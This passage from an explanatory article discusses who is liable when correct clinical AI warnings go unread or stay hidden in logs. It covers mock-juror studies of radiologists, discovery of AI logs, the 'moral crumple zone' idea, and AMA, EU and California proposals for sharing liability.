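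The hospital could be at fault if it let staff receive too many false alarms or gave them too little time to review the alerts. The developer has a strong defence because its software gave the right answer, but a patient might argue that the developer set the threshold so low that nobody could take the alerts seriously. In a study, the sponsor could face the same argument if it chose the threshold.

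### If nobody read the warning

If an alert appears on a screen but nobody reads it, the clinician's liability would depend on whether a careful colleague would have opened it. Missing a pop-up that blocks the screen is harder to excuse than missing a small yellow bell. The hospital has to decide who covers the alerts at night and when somebody is off sick. If the software failed to display the alert properly, the developer or installer may be responsible. A sponsor could be responsible if its protocol relied on alerts that it knew staff were not opening. Hospitals have long faced claims over laboratory results that nobody opened, and courts would probably treat unread alerts similarly.

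When an AI's correct warning went only into a log, the treating clinician has the best defence, because they could not have acted on it. They could still be liable for missing signs they could have found themselves. A doctor who fails to examine a patient with chest pain and a racing heart may be negligent whether or not an AI was used.

The hospital, the research sponsor and any developer whose engineers could read the log would have to explain why nobody passed the warning on. No court appears to have ruled on a hidden AI output, but American courts have reached different conclusions in cases about other hidden research results.

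*Ande v. Rock* (2002) is the closest parallel. Researchers in Wisconsin screened newborns for cystic fibrosis and withheld the results for a randomly chosen half. Parents of an affected child in that half sued. A state appeals court upheld the dismissal of their case, partly because the researchers had no doctor-patient relationship with the family.

*Grimes v. Kennedy Krieger Institute* (2001) concerned researchers who measured lead dust in the homes of young children in Baltimore. One mother alleged that they had waited months to tell her about high readings. Maryland's highest court allowed the case to proceed and held that a research consent agreement can create a special relationship in which researchers have a duty to warn participants of danger.

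A claim over a hidden sepsis warning would therefore depend on state law, what the consent form promised and whether anyone had read the log. Ethics approval would help the sponsor show that its plan was reasonable but would not make the sponsor immune from liability.

The patient would also have to prove that the warning would have made a difference, which may be the hardest part. In the Taiwanese ECG trial, 23% of the high-risk patients died in the control arm and 16% in the alert arm. If the alerts caused the whole difference, they would have saved seven of every 23 high-risk control patients who died:

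(23 − 16) / 23 ≈ 30%

Civil courts usually require proof that a claim is more likely true than not, meaning a probability above 50%. On these figures, the family of a control patient could not meet that standard without more evidence about that patient, even though the trial suggests that hiding the scores led to deaths. Some American states allow a claim for a lost chance of survival, with damages reduced in proportion to the chance lost.

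After a study ends, the hospital no longer has a scientific reason to hide outputs, so it needs a clinical one. The Bern team had a clinical reason when it stopped showing alarms to doctors who were already at the bedside. A hospital that left a tool in shadow mode for a year because nobody had decided what to do with it would have a much weaker defence.

### How do mock jurors judge a missed finding?

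Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues have run experiments on how ordinary people judge a radiologist who misses something. The first, published in *NEJM AI* in May 2025, involved 1,334 US adults, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes the two invented lawsuits. In one, the radiologist missed a brain bleed in a stroke patient. In the other, the radiologist missed a chest abnormality, which delayed treatment and led to the patient's death.

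Participants each got one of five versions at random. One did not mention AI. The other four varied in whether the AI flagged the problem or missed it too, and in whether participants were told how often the AI was wrong.

In the brain case, about 73% of participants found against the radiologist when the AI had flagged the bleed, a figure also given on a vendor's blog, in AZmed's *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*. The share was about 56% when the story did not mention AI and 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed. According to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, participants were less likely to find against the radiologist when given information about the AI's error rate. In the brain case, the share fell from about 73% to about 49%.

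The 2026 follow-up tested the order of work. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that the team randomized nearly 300 mock jurors to two versions of a case. In both, the AI flagged a brain bleed and the radiologist wrongly called the scan normal. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) adds that the patient then received a clot-dissolving drug, which worsened the bleeding and caused permanent injury.

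One group read about a radiologist who looked at the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. The other group read about a radiologist who looked at the scan alone first, then again with the AI's result. Nearly 75% of the first group thought the radiologist had failed in their duty of care, compared with 53% of the second. If the groups were of equal size, the 95% margin of error on this 22-point difference is about 11 points, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 11 to 33 points.

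The second radiologist made the same mistake twice and harmed the patient just as badly, so participants apparently gave credit for the extra effort. Bernstein told AJMC (2026) that double reading takes longer but should reduce liability, and that each practice has to weigh the added time against the lower liability. However, the experiment can't show whether double reading catches more bleeds, and the veterinary radiologists who read first were also less likely to accept correct advice. Double reading could therefore take up a lot of a hospital's reading time and protect its doctors in court without helping patients much.

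These were short written cases, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and argue with each other. Most malpractice claims never reach a jury, but the results may still matter for settlements, because lawyers base offers on what they expect a jury to do.

The experiments don't show how jurors would react to a hidden output. The mock jurors judged a radiologist who had the AI's result, and they weren't asked to divide the blame between the radiologist and a hospital or sponsor. Jurors might well forgive a clinician who never saw the alert and blame whoever hid it. The finding about error rates probably still applies to hidden outputs, so a jury that sees one ignored warning should also learn what share of that tool's warnings were false.

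### Can a patient's lawyer demand the log?

In American federal courts, each side can demand material that is relevant, proportionate to the needs of the case and not legally privileged. State courts have similar rules. A log entry about the patient who is suing would normally qualify, and labeling it "research only" does not make it privileged.

Some research and safety records have special legal protection. A federal certificate of confidentiality shields identifiable, sensitive research information from court orders, and research funded by the National Institutes of Health that uses such information is covered automatically. But participants can agree to the release of their own information, so a patient who wants the log for their own case may be able to get it. Federal patient safety law and state peer-review laws can protect a hospital's confidential analysis of an accident, but generally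 not records that exist separately from that analysis. A lawyer might obtain the 02:10 sepsis alert but not the minutes of the meeting where staff discussed it.

Once a hospital can reasonably expect a lawsuit, it has to preserve the relevant log entries, and a court can penalize it for deleting them. This may tempt some hospitals to log as little as possible. Clinicians would often be worse off with less logging, since a record that the alert never reached a screen may be their best evidence. A hospital would also need the log to show how often the tool raised false alarms.

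### The reviewer as a crumple zone

In a 2019 article, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone." A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that in a highly automated system, the nearest human can absorb the blame and protect the technology and its makers, even if that person had little control over what happened.

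One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors. The pilots then made serious mistakes, but automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude, and they had to take over at a very difficult moment. A physician who has approved hundreds of correct renewals and then misses a dangerous one is in a similar position.

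The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' group, argues that physicians should not have to stand between AI and harm when much of the tool's development and use is beyond their control. Vaidya (2026) reports this view in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*. Bettelheim gives the AMA's example of a plausible recommendation based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis. The physician may have no way to check the inputs.

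Negligence law offers physicians some protection, because the standard is what a careful colleague would have done. A physician sued for missing an error like those in the message experiment could argue that most colleagues would have missed it too. The same evidence would count against a hospital that relied on physician review to keep patients safe.

Defenders of review can reply that patients can hold a licensed physician to account, as in the argument about Utah's renewals, and that the physician also has something to lose. A medical board can order a physician to do more training or to stop practising. The AMA's *Who can be licensed as a physician?* gives the answer "Not AI" in its title. If no physician is responsible for a decision, the patient may have to sue a small company that has since closed.

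This reply is convincing only when the physician has the information, time and authority to change the outcome. Without these, the threat of losing their licence cannot make them better at finding the error. It may make them refuse every renewal, which would also harm patients.

### Proposals for sharing liability

*Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?* (Muoio, 2026) reports that on 29 October 2026 the AMA published a framework that divides responsibility among physicians, developers and the organisations that use the tools. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the framework also targets vendors' indemnification clauses. Such a clause makes one party to a contract pay for the other's losses, so a vendor with enough bargaining power can pass the cost of its own faulty software on to a clinic.

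In November, the AMA called for laws to protect physicians when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. It also wants AI companies to carry liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. It says hospitals, insurers and vendors that require physicians to use a particular product should be responsible for the harmful errors that result.

*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that healthcare providers' groups asked the FDA to make developers responsible for safety and performance, arguing that developers are best able to evaluate their own tools. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, wants the FDA to keep its current approach and avoid imposing monitoring duties that add work regardless of a product's risk.

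The providers have a good point about design faults, which a single clinic can rarely find. But a developer cannot know that a hospital has connected its tool to the wrong laboratory field or given reviewers 20 seconds per case. It makes sense to assign responsibility for each kind of error to the party that could have prevented it most easily.

A legal shield for physicians also reduces what patients recover if nobody else can pay. Suppose a jury awards a patient $1 million and assigns 50% of the fault to the developer, 30% to the hospital and 20% to the physician. If each defendant pays only its own share, the developer is bankrupt and uninsured, and the law protects the physician, the patient receives only the hospital's $300,000. A legislature should therefore not adopt the shield the AMA proposes without the compulsory insurance it also proposes.

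The EU is making it easier to claim against developers. Its new Product Liability Directive covers software and lets an injured person claim compensation for a defective product without proving negligence. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. If a defective tool and a careless doctor together cause an injury, the doctor's mistake does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the patient, although the manufacturer may be able to recover part of the money from others. Courts can also order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and if the manufacturer refuses, they will presume the product was defective.

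Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation and argue that someone else was at fault.

None of these proposals or laws specifically covers a correct warning that stays in a log. Until one does, a hospital and its vendor can state in their contract who reads the hidden outputs, who must call the ward and whose insurance pays if nobody calls. But the contract can't take away the patient's right to sue either one.
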